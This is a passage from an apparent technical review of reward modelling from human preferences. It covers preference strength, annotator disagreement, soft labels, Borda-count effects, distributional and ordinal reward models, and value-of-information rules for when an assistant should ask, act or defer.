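Every comparison ranks above the anchor, so training preserves the direction of each preference by pushing the chosen option's score above the rejected one's. A group with only one comparison and the anchor gives exactly the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can also include answers that come with no indication of preference strength.

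### Agreement, stated strength and response time

Kaufmann and colleagues compared several signals on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,500 pairs of chatbot answers. Four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight. For training, the researchers kept one of the four choices for each pair, picked at random, and ranked the pairs by each signal. They trained each reward model 30 times on different splits of the data and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model picks out good answers.

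| Strength signal | Score on RewardBench 2 | Difference from Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | – |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Stated strength, clear or slight | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |

Response time did no better than a random order, and both did much worse than ignoring strength, so a developer should check that a signal reflects preference strength before training on it. In the smaller kidney study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so response time can be informative in a simple task. But MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and write justifications, and their recorded times included this work. Those times had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text and almost none with how much the four annotators agreed.

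The small gain from stated strength was not statistically significant. This was a hard test of stated strength, because it has only two levels and the method can't rank two "slight" answers against each other. A third of the comparisons were left unpaired and provided no information about strength.

Agreement performed clearly best, but it also used more information. The paper reports that it matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, which is a saving only for a developer who already has four judgements of each pair. The extra information doesn't explain the whole gain, because a Bradley–Terry model given the same agreement scores as soft labels (the subject of the next section) improved by only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

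### Checking whether a model has learned strength

A reward model can pick the right winner every time and still get all the strengths wrong, so accuracy is a poor test of whether it has learned them. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a separate measure, the Pearson Distance Correlation. It takes many pairs of options and compares the true utilities u with the model's scores s:

PDC = correlation between |u(A) − u(B)| and |s(A) − s(B)|

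The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. A value of 1 means that the predicted and true gaps have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

They tested it on simulated people who answered faster when their preference was stronger. With 50 comparisons to learn from and some random errors in the answers, Bradley–Terry had an average PDC of 0.53 and ResponseRank 0.68. When the researchers shuffled the response times, ResponseRank's PDC fell to 0.26, so its advantage came from the times. ResponseRank also predicted choices more accurately, at 81% against 77% for Bradley–Terry.

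A model can get a PDC above zero without learning how strong each preference is, because the order of the options alone gives some information about the distances between them. Suppose three options have true utilities of 0, 1 and 4, and a model that knows only their order scores them 0, 1 and 2. The true gaps are 1, 3 and 4, and the predicted gaps are 1, 1 and 2, which gives a PDC of 0.76. A model that reversed the order would also get 0.76. Developers should therefore report accuracy alongside PDC, and compare the model's PDC with the PDC of evenly spaced scores.

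Nobody knows a real person's true utilities, so researchers can't compute the measure exactly outside simulations. They could replace the true utility gaps with willingness to pay or votes from a fixed budget, but a low value might then reflect errors in either the model or the replacement data.

### Does agreement between people measure strength?

If everyone had the same utilities and differed only by random noise, agreement would be a good measure of strength, because fewer people would pick the worse option by mistake when the gap between the two was larger. Some evidence fits this. Khorasani and colleagues checked how often one HelpSteer3 annotator agreed when all the others favoured the same answer. The annotator agreed 96.4% of the time when the others' preferences were weak, and 100% of the time when they were moderate or strong. However, the 100% figure covers nearly 4,000 votes,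 which looks too good to be true. The dataset's publishers may already have removed judgements that were far from the rest.

People's utilities differ, especially when values conflict. Suppose half of a group feels strongly that an assistant should keep a worrying message private, and the other half feels just as strongly that it should alert someone. Agreement is zero, so ResponseRank would rank this comparison near the bottom for preference strength, beside questions nobody cares about. Agreement can just as easily overstate the strength of a preference. It would count people's forced choices between the kidney patients with three and four drinks a week as a strong preference, though most people flipped a coin when they could.

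The score that Kaufmann and colleagues used involves the same confusion. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes for the other answer, and divides by four.

| Four annotators' votes | Agreement score |
|---|---|
| Four clear votes for A | 1 |
| Four slight votes for A | 0.5 |
| Three clear votes for A, one clear vote for B | 0.5 |
| Two clear votes for A, two clear votes for B | 0 |

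Four people who mildly prefer A get the same score as three who strongly prefer A and one who strongly prefers B. The score also includes stated strength, so the MultiPref comparison of "agreement" with "stated strength" was partly a comparison of four people's stated strengths with one person's.

Agreement among annotators does show how safely a developer can predict the next person's choice. This probably explains why training on agreement did well on RewardBench 2, where it improved on Bradley–Terry mainly in safety, mathematics and a category that tests ties. In mathematics, an annotator who disagrees with the other three has usually made a mistake, so it makes sense to trust unanimous answers more. But an annotator who puts privacy above safety when the other three don't may not have made a mistake.

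For contested values, a developer would do better to rank each person's comparisons using signals from that person, such as graded answers or how they divide a fixed number of votes. ResponseRank allows this because its groups can consist of one person's answers. A comparison that divides people evenly but matters to all of them would then rank near the top for both sides. The reward model would still receive opposite answers to the same question, and it couldn't match both because it gives each option only one score.

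## Training on doubt and disagreement

A single score per option can hide whether people are unsure or disagree with each other. Suppose ten people each pick X over Y 60% of the time, while in another group of ten, six always pick X and four always pick Y. If a developer pools the answers within each group, both groups favour X 60% of the time, with a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.41, even though only the people in the first group are wavering.

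Collecting one anonymous answer from each of a million more people would not tell the groups apart, but asking the same people twice would. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) codes each answer as +1 or −1 and proves that

disagreement between people − disagreement within one person = τ / 2

Here τ measures how much people's average answers vary from person to person. If each group stands for a large population, two people picked at random from the same group disagree 48% of the time in both groups (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The waverers also contradict themselves 48% of the time, so their τ is 0. The settled people never contradict themselves, so their τ is 0.96.

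A developer may not have to repeat every question. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that the usual ways of fitting a model cannot recover this variation from anonymous answers, but that linking two answers from the same person is enough to recover it. They train a model to predict how one person will answer a pair of questions, then give it the same question as both halves of the pair. If the data contain few real repeats, the model has to extrapolate, so including some would be sensible.

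### Soft labels

The simplest way to keep doubt in the training data is a soft label, which replaces "X wins" with a target t between 0 and 1, such as the share of votes for X. The loss becomes

loss = −t × ln P(X over Y) − (1 − t) × ln P(Y over X)

The loss is lowest when P(X over Y) equals the label t, so a label of 0.6 pulls the score gap toward 0.41 and a label of 0.9 pulls it toward 2.20. If the gap is already 2.20 and the label is 0.6, training reduces the gap, whereas a plain "X wins" label would increase it further.

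Training on a soft label of 0.6 for X has the same effect as training on six separate wins for X and four for Y. The soft label improves only on majority voting, which discards the four wins for Y. It also doesn't distinguish people who waver from people who are settled.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained small reward models on MultiPref using either vote shares or majority verdicts. The models trained on vote shares did better on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers (59.3% accuracy against 57.1%), and their predicted probabilities were closer to the truth. Those trained on majority verdicts did better on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), where most pairs have a clearly better answer and a dissenting vote is more likely to be a mistake. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning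 and Calibration* (2026) found that soft labels for images mainly improved calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match people's answers.

Vote shares are unreliable when there are few votes. If 60% of people favour X, four voters will be unanimous about 16% of the time. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes an image dataset with about 51 labels per picture, far more than most preference datasets have. A model can make up for having few labels per question by learning from many similar questions, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that some training objectives recover the right probabilities on average even from one label per question. But a language model supplied the labels for that paper's large-scale tests, so the tests measure how well a judge learns another model's uncertainty, not people's.

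### Hidden context and the Borda count

Concern about developers pooling different people's answers goes back largely to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who is answering, what day it is, or whether the instructions asked for helpful answers or harmless ones.

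They proved that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another option. Suppose an assistant receives a worrying message and can keep it private, tell a friend of the sender, or tell the police. Six of ten people prefer these options in that order. The other four prefer telling a friend, then telling the police, then keeping it private.

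| Option | Against "private" | Against "friend" | Against "police" | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it private | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tell a friend | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Tell the police | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers keeping the message private to each of the other two options, but telling a friend has the highest Borda count. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.24 for "private", 1.55 for "friend" and 0 for "police". These scores imply that 58% of people would rather tell a friend than keep the message private, but only 40% would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-like training.

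The result is arguably a good compromise, since everybody ranks telling a friend first or second. But if the developer leaves the police option out of the data, keeping the message private comes top instead. This dependence on an option that nobody ranks first is harder to defend.

Shirali and colleagues showed that DPO ranks options in the same way. They used 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys to test how much the choice of alternatives matters. Changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

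Borda counts also ignore how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A poorer minority badly needs the information. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing it and 20% gain 10, showing it raises average utility by 1.2 units. If the 20% gain only 3, hiding it is better. The votes are the same in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Bradley–Terry training does rank options correctly by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, but disagreements about values rarely do that.

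### Learning only from unanimous answers

A developer who knows which type of person gave each answer can recover the average. Suppose one type picks X 90% of the time and another 40%. Both pick X in 36% of cases and both pick Y in 6%, so when they agree, the odds are 6 to 1 for X. The logarithm of 6 is 1.79, which is the sum of the two types' score gaps (2.20 and −0.41). Shirali and colleagues used this fact to build a training loss that uses only cases where every type agrees. They prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best model for the average must discard every disagreement.

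In a test with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text, a reward model trained on unanimous answers agreed with the users' average utility in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For models trained directly, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. However, the simulation queried all three types of user repeatedly until they agreed, which would be very expensive with real people. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores wastes less data but takes more computation.

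### A spread for every answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs an average r and a spread s, and

P(A over B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

This is Thurstone's formula, except that each answer has its own spread. Another version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

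They tested both on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones. When they used averages and spreads, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone, and 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure revealed the conflict between the two goals, even though the method had no information about which instructions each rater had followed.

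The spread can also make a system more cautious. The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time. For the version with fixed score levels, the rate was 32.1% when they used its average scores, but 13.4% when they judged each answer by the first percentile of its scores, a near-worst case. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

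### Why a spread needs anchors

These spreads are hard to interpret because choices show only the ratio of the score gap to the noise. Multiplying every score and spread in the dataset by the same factor would be harmless, but people compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own factor. With two answers per prompt, the data provide one probability for four unknowns: two scores and two spreads.

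Fang and colleagues solve this with two anchors, fixed quality thresholds that an answer either reaches or doesn't. If z₁ and z₂ are the values that Φ turns into the chances of reaching thresholds T₁ and T₂, then

s = (T₂ − T₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = T₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". An answer that 84% of people call acceptable and 50% call good has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the average is still 1, but the spread is 2.

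The experiments used four datasets with several votes per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. With the HelpSteer3 data and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on RewardBench was 79.4% for Bradley–Terry with soft labels, 78.7% for a spread without anchors, and 79.9% to 83.8% for a spread with anchors. But after training on MultiPref, the anchored version that did best in the HelpSteer3 test scored 58.2% on people's preferences, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

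The anchor labels came from other AI models, and the baselines didn't receive them, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger judge. The spread may also partly measure how hard that judge's verdicts are to predict, rather than how much people disagree. A developer who wants to measure human disagreement should get the anchor labels from people, for example by asking them whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is good.

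### Ratings from 1 to 9

The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* needs no separate spread. It gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model already assigns to those digits. Then

P(A over B) = sum over ratings k of (chance that A gets k × chance that B gets less than k)

If answer A always gets a rating of 6, while answer B gets 3 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4, the formula gives A a 60% chance of winning. The two peaks in B's ratings show that people either like it or dislike it, which an average and a spread would hide. The formula counts equal ratings as a win for neither answer.

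Some training examples also carry a label of "good", "normal" or "bad", which guides the ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on about 130,000 examples. Without the quality labels, their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best existing model they list. In a fairer comparison, against the same Qwen model trained with a Bradley–Terry loss, the advantage was 1.1 to 2.1 points. Calibration improved much more, with the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy falling from 26.7% before training to 10.6% after it, and to 5.2% with quality labels.

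The paper suggests that two-peaked ratings could represent disagreement between annotators, but these tests compare the model with a single correct label. A model could do well on them by learning which answers are hard to judge, without learning which answers people disagree about.

### Sensitivity that varies

Another approach keeps a single score for each answer but lets people differ in how sharply they respond to it. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace DPO's fixed β with a whole distribution:

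P(A over B) = average over β of 1 / (1 + e^(−β × g))

The gap g is the difference between the two answers' values of ln(p/q), the quantity that DPO uses as a reward. Training fits the distribution of β together with the model.

MixDPO makes the model react less to surprising labels than a fixed β would. Suppose half of all labels have a β of 0.5 and half have 4, and a label favours an answer that currently trails by 3. Under a fixed β of 2.25, the average of the two, this label would push on the gap about five times as hard as under MixDPO, which treats the label as probably coming from someone who barely distinguishes between the answers.

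Imai and colleagues trained two small models on PRISM, on Community Alignment (a dataset with value-laden prompts from several cultures) and on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those the same model gave before preference training. The table shows win rates for DPO and for MixDPO with either a lognormal or a gamma distribution. Stars mark statistically significant differences from DPO.

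| Data | Model | DPO | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6%* | 62.3%* |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6%* |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2%* |
| Anthropic | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9%* |

The lognormal version never does worse than DPO, but its gain is significant in only one of six cases. The gamma version is much worse on Anthropic's data, so the paper's claim that its method doesn't reduce overall performance holds only for the lognormal version.

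MixDPO also can't represent people who want opposite things. β is always positive, so whenever X scores higher than Y, the model treats everyone as at least as likely to pick X. If six people firmly prefer X and four firmly prefer Y, MixDPO can fit that split only as a mix such as 20% of people who always recognize that X is better and 80% who choose at random. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

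Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, do allow for such disagreement. They sort judgements into groups by the value behind them, and give each group its own scores and its own temperature u:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)) / u))

A gap of 2.20 means a 90% chance of picking A at a temperature of 1, but only 75% at a temperature of 2. A group can therefore have a low temperature if its members mostly agree and a high one if they waver. If a judgement involves several values, the model averages their temperatures.

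On Anthropic's data, this method predicted 64% of choices correctly, compared with 61% for training on majority labels and 61% and 63% for two other methods that used the value groups. Its probabilities were well calibrated across the groups. On DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations with safety ratings from many people, the researchers grouped raters by demographics and predicted the ratings without temperatures. The method scored 0.76, where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.66 for majority labels and 0.71 to 0.73 for the other group-based methods.

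The comparison with 63% is the most informative, because both models were given the value group for each test judgement. A deployed system would have to find out the group or guess it. *SP^2DPO* (2026) avoids the need for groups by giving every pair its own temperature, but that temperature depends on ratings of strength and confidence supplied by language models.

### Fuzzy votes

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns each vote into a triangular fuzzy number, which has a lowest, a central and a highest value. "A is slightly better" becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), and "A is clearly better" becomes (0.8, 0.9, 1.0). The method combines votes across criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, giving less weight to people far from the consensus and to criteria on which people disagree. It then uses the average of the three resulting values as a soft label for DPO.

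The triangles seem to make no difference to the calculation. Each one extends 0.1 on either side of its centre, and every step treats the two sides alike, so the final average is the same as it would be with the central values alone. The researchers nevertheless report 90.0% accuracy with triangles and 85.5% without. Unless their code differs from their formulas, this gap must come from chance or some other detail of training.

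The consensus weights affect the label. Suppose three of four annotators say A is clearly better and one says B is. A plain average of their central values gives a label of 0.70. With the paper's settings, the dissenter gets about 7% of the weight instead of 25%, and the label rises to about 0.83. Reducing the dissenter's influence this way is odd for a method that aims to preserve minority views.

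Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets and compared their method with DPO and its variants, which were all trained on majority votes. On 200 MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, their method was right 90.0% of the time, DPO 79.5% and SimPO 89.5%. It was also best at distinguishing these pairs from 200 where annotators disagreed, scoring 0.81 against 0.75 for DPO on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They also measured how close each model's predictions stayed to 50% on the contested pairs. Their method scored 0.921 and the untrained model 0.920, so the training mostly preserved existing uncertainty.

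### Whether surer people should count for more

Weighting people by confidence can change which option wins. Suppose six people are 60% sure of X, while four are 95% sure of Y. X wins a simple vote by six to four. If the developer averages their probabilities instead, support for X is (6 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.05) / 10 = 38%, and Y wins.

The case for weighting is that an unsure answer is weaker evidence of what someone wants. In the purchase experiments, people who were only "probably sure" hardly seemed to consider the price. An answer from someone with no opinion shouldn't cancel out an answer from someone who has thought about the question for years. Another problem with simple voting is that the majority can outvote the low-income students, even though the students care far more about the grants than the majority cares about avoiding them.

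A person's confidence shows that an answer is really theirs, but not that it should override anyone else's. On questions of fact, surer people may deserve more weight because they are more often right. On questions of value, a person may be sure because they have never considered the other side, while someone who has carefully weighed privacy against safety may still have doubts. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts give intense preferences too little weight, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Weighting answers by intensity would increase the influence of a fanatic as well as that of a student who needs a grant.

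People can also exaggerate how sure they are. If all ten people were really 60% sure, average support for X would be 52%. The four who favour Y could reverse the result by claiming to be 95% sure. Ordinary comparisons don't fully prevent misreporting either, since voters can gain from it under a Borda count. In the earlier example, the six people who want the message kept private could rank the police above the friend, which would lower the friend's Borda count from 70% to 40% and make "private" the winner.

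Some developers instead give more weight to comparisons on which annotators agree. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and gives contested comparisons less weight. If the annotators are equally reliable, a nine-to-one split gets a weight of about 0.53 before a final adjustment, and a six-to-four split gets about 0.03. A soft label of 0.6 would train the model to predict that people are almost evenly divided, but a comparison with a weight of 0.03 has almost no effect on training, so other data will determine the score gap.

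*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should handle disagreement among raters according to how subjective the task is. They should correct careless rating and unclear instructions, but keep disagreement that arises because the question has no single answer. Down-weighting contested comparisons therefore suits arithmetic much better than privacy and safety.

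Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average of people's utilities, with equal weights unless there is a strong reason to do otherwise, such as helping disadvantaged people. But equal weights don't ensure equal influence, because noisy answers shrink a person's Bradley–Terry scores. In an equally weighted average, someone who picks X over Y nine times out of ten outweighs five people who pick Y six times out of ten, even if each of them cares just as much as she does.

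Rescaling everyone's scores to the same spread would remove this advantage, but it would also hide any real difference in how much people care, as an equal budget of votes would. Choice data cannot show which scale is fair, however much of it is collected.

Developers can also avoid combining people into one score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of reward models so that, for each pair of answers, the share of models that prefer one answer matches the share of people who do. With ten models, six would favour X and four would favour Y for both the settled group and the waverers. A developer therefore still needs repeated answers from each person to know whether the split represents opposing camps or people whose answers change from day to day.

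When a developer needs a single score, I would use confidence to estimate what each person wants, and decide separately how much weight to give each person. The developer can then easily compute the result with equal votes, equal budgets and confidence weights. If all three agree, the choice of weights doesn't matter. If they conflict, as they do for the six people who are 60% sure and the four who are 95% sure, the developer has to choose whose preferences win, and should disclose which rule it used.

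## Deciding when to act, ask or leave the choice to people

After training, a system has to act on values that it knows only roughly. Suppose an assistant has received a worrying message, and its model of the respondent gives a 60% chance that privacy should come first for her and a 40% chance that safety should. An assistant that follows the more probable value stays silent. But if silence is better by only 1 when privacy should come first, and an alert is better by 4 when safety should, the expected advantage of the alert is

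0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0

The assistant should therefore alert someone. Silence has the higher expected utility only if the chance that privacy should come first is above 80%.

The 60% is the model's probability that she leans towards privacy, which differs from how often she picks it. Her six answers out of ten gave a 73% chance that she leans that way, and even then the alert comes out ahead by 0.35. The calculation also needs the 1 and the 4 to be on a common scale, such as one based on her own switching point.

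### What a question is worth

The assistant can also ask her first. Suppose an alert is worse than silence by 2 with probability 0.6 and better by 2 with probability 0.4. Without asking, the assistant should stay silent, because an alert loses 0.4 on average. If it asks and always gets the right answer, it sends the alert only when that is better, which gains 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average. If the question takes time and attention worth 0.3 to her, the net gain from asking is 0.5.

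People sometimes give the wrong answer, though. If her answer is right with probability r, whichever option is better, then

value of asking = 0.4 × r × 2 − 0.6 × (1 − r) × 2 − 0.3 = 2r − 1.5

Asking is therefore worthwhile only if she is right more than 75% of the time. If she is right less than 60% of the time, asking would not help even if it had no downside, because the assistant can be right 60% of the time without asking.

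Some preferences probably fail this test. If two answers are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree 62.5% of the time. In the small retest of chatbot comparisons described earlier, people repeated their "slightly better" choices 58.6% of the time and their "much better" choices 73.9% of the time. If all the changes came from independent errors, single answers would be right about 71% and 85% of the time, so only the "much better" answers would be worth 0.3. These estimates are rough because people can also repeat a mistake.

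When the assistant is 95% sure that the alert is worse, even a perfect answer would gain only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 on average, which is less than the value lost by asking. If the alert were instead better by 10 in the remaining 5% of cases, the average gain would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the assistant should ask. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore be a poor rule, because the decision also depends on how much better the alert might be.

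### Choosing the next question

Designers of interactive software have long weighed questions this way. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea back to Eric Horvitz's principles for such software, which recommend using dialogue to settle important uncertainties while taking its costs into account. *Value of Information* (2026) states the rule for language-model agents:

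net value of a question = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now − cost

The first term averages over the possible answers. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs, and repeats the calculation. When no question has a positive net value, it stops asking and acts.

A common alternative, asking whatever reduces uncertainty most, can waste questions. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the respondent would rather receive alerts by email or by phone, and the wrong choice means a loss of 0.1. It is also 90% sure that she would accept a call to the police, but calling against her wishes would mean a loss of 10. The question about email removes a full bit of uncertainty and is worth 0.05. The question about the police removes only 0.47 bits but is worth 1.0, because it prevents a 10% chance of a loss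 of 10.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no positive information value if its answer can't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its actions. Permissions matter because an assistant may be sure that a user would want it to call the police and still need to ask, if she has never authorised it to. By the same principle, there is little point in asking her "privacy or safety?" again if she finds them incomparable. It would be better to give her a fact she lacks, or to ask whether she wants to make the decision herself.

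*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that makes this calculation in ordinary language. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each candidate question, the system simulates the user's answer, updates the scores and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks a question only if the estimated value of asking is higher than that of acting immediately.

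REVOIR satisfied about 50% of users' hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk", on a benchmark of simulated cooking tasks. A system that always asked satisfied nearly the same share but asked eleven times as many questions. When REVOIR was also given other users' preferences as examples, it reached 59% for those users and 56% for new ones. A model that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned to ask questions reached 44% and asked about five times as many. REVOIR was also tested on ambiguous factual questions, using GPT-5.4-mini, against two variants. One maximised information gain, and the other asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. Both were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

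REVOIR also asked less when users could correct it afterwards, because corrections provide information too. A correction can fix a recipe, but it can't make a message private again once an assistant has sent it to the police. Language models simulated the users in these tests, and real people may give less helpful answers. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

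How much a question burdens a person depends on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents with several tasks that share one person's attention. If an agent searches for the missing information on one task, the person is free to help with another, and an agent can often do other work while it waits for an answer. An assistant that calculates the burden of each question separately could easily ask too many.

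### Questions that separate similar people

The assistant can sometimes predict behaviour well without knowing which values produce it. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, studied this problem with simulated players of the ultimatum game. One player demands part of a sum of 1,000, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

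Each simulated proposer had two hidden numbers. One was how much it valued wealth over fairness, which determined the demand it would make on its own values. The other was the weight w that it gave to those values, with the rest going to the social norm:

demand = w × demand based on values + (1 − w) × demand based on the norm

The norm was the midpoint between the lowest demand that responders had rejected and the highest they had accepted. If the norm is 600, a player whose values suggest 700 and whose w is 1/2 demands 650, as does a player whose values suggest 750 and whose w is 1/3. If the norm falls to 540, the first player demands 620 and the second 610, so their demands now distinguish them.

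The researchers searched for the pairs of numbers that best fitted each proposer's demands. After ten rounds, only 57.4% of proposers had a single best-fitting pair. The program then played the responder in extra rounds, accepting or rejecting demands in ways that would shift the norm. This raised the figure to 86.7%, with an average of 8.2 extra interactions. Asking instead what the proposer would have demanded if an earlier opponent had replied differently raised it from 57.4% to 83.5%, with an average of only 1.8 extra interactions.

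A well-chosen hypothetical question can replace many ordinary ones. But the simulated players made no mistakes and followed a fixed rule that the program already knew. A real person might find it hard to imagine how a different reply in round six would have affected her next demand. A unique best fit can also be wrong when the answers contain noise. Both methods also aim to identify the player's values even when the same action is best under every remaining possibility, so the extra questions can't improve the decision.

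### Choosing within a range of weights

Calculating expected utility requires a probability for each possible set of values. If the respondent knows only that privacy should get between 40% and 70% of the weight, the assistant may have no good reason to consider some weights in that range more likely than others. Two older rules from decision theory require only the range.

Maximin picks the option with the best worst-case score. In the earlier comparison of AI assistants, A is strong on privacy and B on safety. A's worst score is 5.0, when privacy has a weight of 0.4, and B's is 5.2, when privacy has a weight of 0.7, so maximin picks B.

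Minimax regret means choosing the option that could lose the least compared with the best option. At 0.4, B scores 6.4 and A scores 5.0, so choosing A could lose 1.4. At 0.7, A scores 6.5 and B scores 5.2, so choosing B could lose 1.3. B's possible loss is smaller, so B is also the choice under this rule.

The rules treat compromises differently than expected utility does. Assistant D, for example, scores 6 on privacy and 5 on safety, and is not the best option at any weight.

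| Rule | A | B | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score, if all weights are equally likely | 5.75 | 5.8 | 5.55 | B |
| Highest worst score (maximin) | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | D |
| Lowest largest regret (minimax regret) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | D |

The two cautious rules, maximin and minimax regret, both pick D, which the stricter shortlisting method would already have dropped. A developer who shortlists that way therefore can't apply either rule to the remaining options.

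Maximin compares only worst cases. If one assistant scores 5.0 at one end of the range and 7.0 at the other, and a second scores 5.1 at both ends, maximin picks the second. It gives up a possible 1.9 to avoid losing 0.1. Minimax regret picks the first, but oddly, its choice between two assistants can change when a third is added. Adding an assistant that scores 10 on privacy and 0 on safety to the original pair raises B's largest regret to 1.8 and leaves A's at 1.4. The rule then switches from B to A, even though it would not pick the new assistant.

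Both rules also depend on the ends of the range, which people often know least precisely. If the lower end is 0.45 instead of 0.4, both pick A over B. Because the two options are so close, asking may be better than relying on either rule. The largest regret also limits the value of an answer, so an assistant that would otherwise choose B can gain at most 1.3 from learning the respondent's weight. If all the weights are equally likely, learning whether hers is above 0.556 gains 0.31 on average, which is just enough to justify asking if the question itself loses 0.3.

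### Keeping options open

A system that can't ask, or gets an unclear answer, may be able to postpone the choice. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) recommend this when estimates of a person's preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable. They argue that the less confident a system is, the more it should favour actions that preserve the person's ability to shape her own future.

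This is one of five constraints they propose, on the grounds that AI systems inevitably influence what people want. Under the other four, a system shouldn't create conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values, lead her to results she will later regret, change her preferences too far or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate.

Kanwal and Tran discuss a simple rule against doing harm, from Carroll and colleagues, that allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every possible reward function. Inaction always passes this test, but hardly any other policy may pass it. An alert about violence would fail if there were any chance that only privacy mattered, however likely the violence was. Kanwal and Tran therefore want a system to preserve useful options instead of doing nothing by default.

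An assistant could hold the worrying message securely and ask the respondent about it that evening. But if the delay adds a 10% risk of a loss of 4, whatever she prefers, the penalty for asking rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Asking is then worthwhile only if her answer is right more than 95% of the time.

Keeping options open can also favour one value over another. Storing the message lets the assistant send an alert later, but a person who puts privacy first may want the message deleted. Kanwal and Tran mention that other researchers measure a person's control by how strongly her actions affect which future states she can reach. They don't specify how to trade that control against her other interests, so their proposal is more a research direction than a decision rule.

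### Letting the person decide

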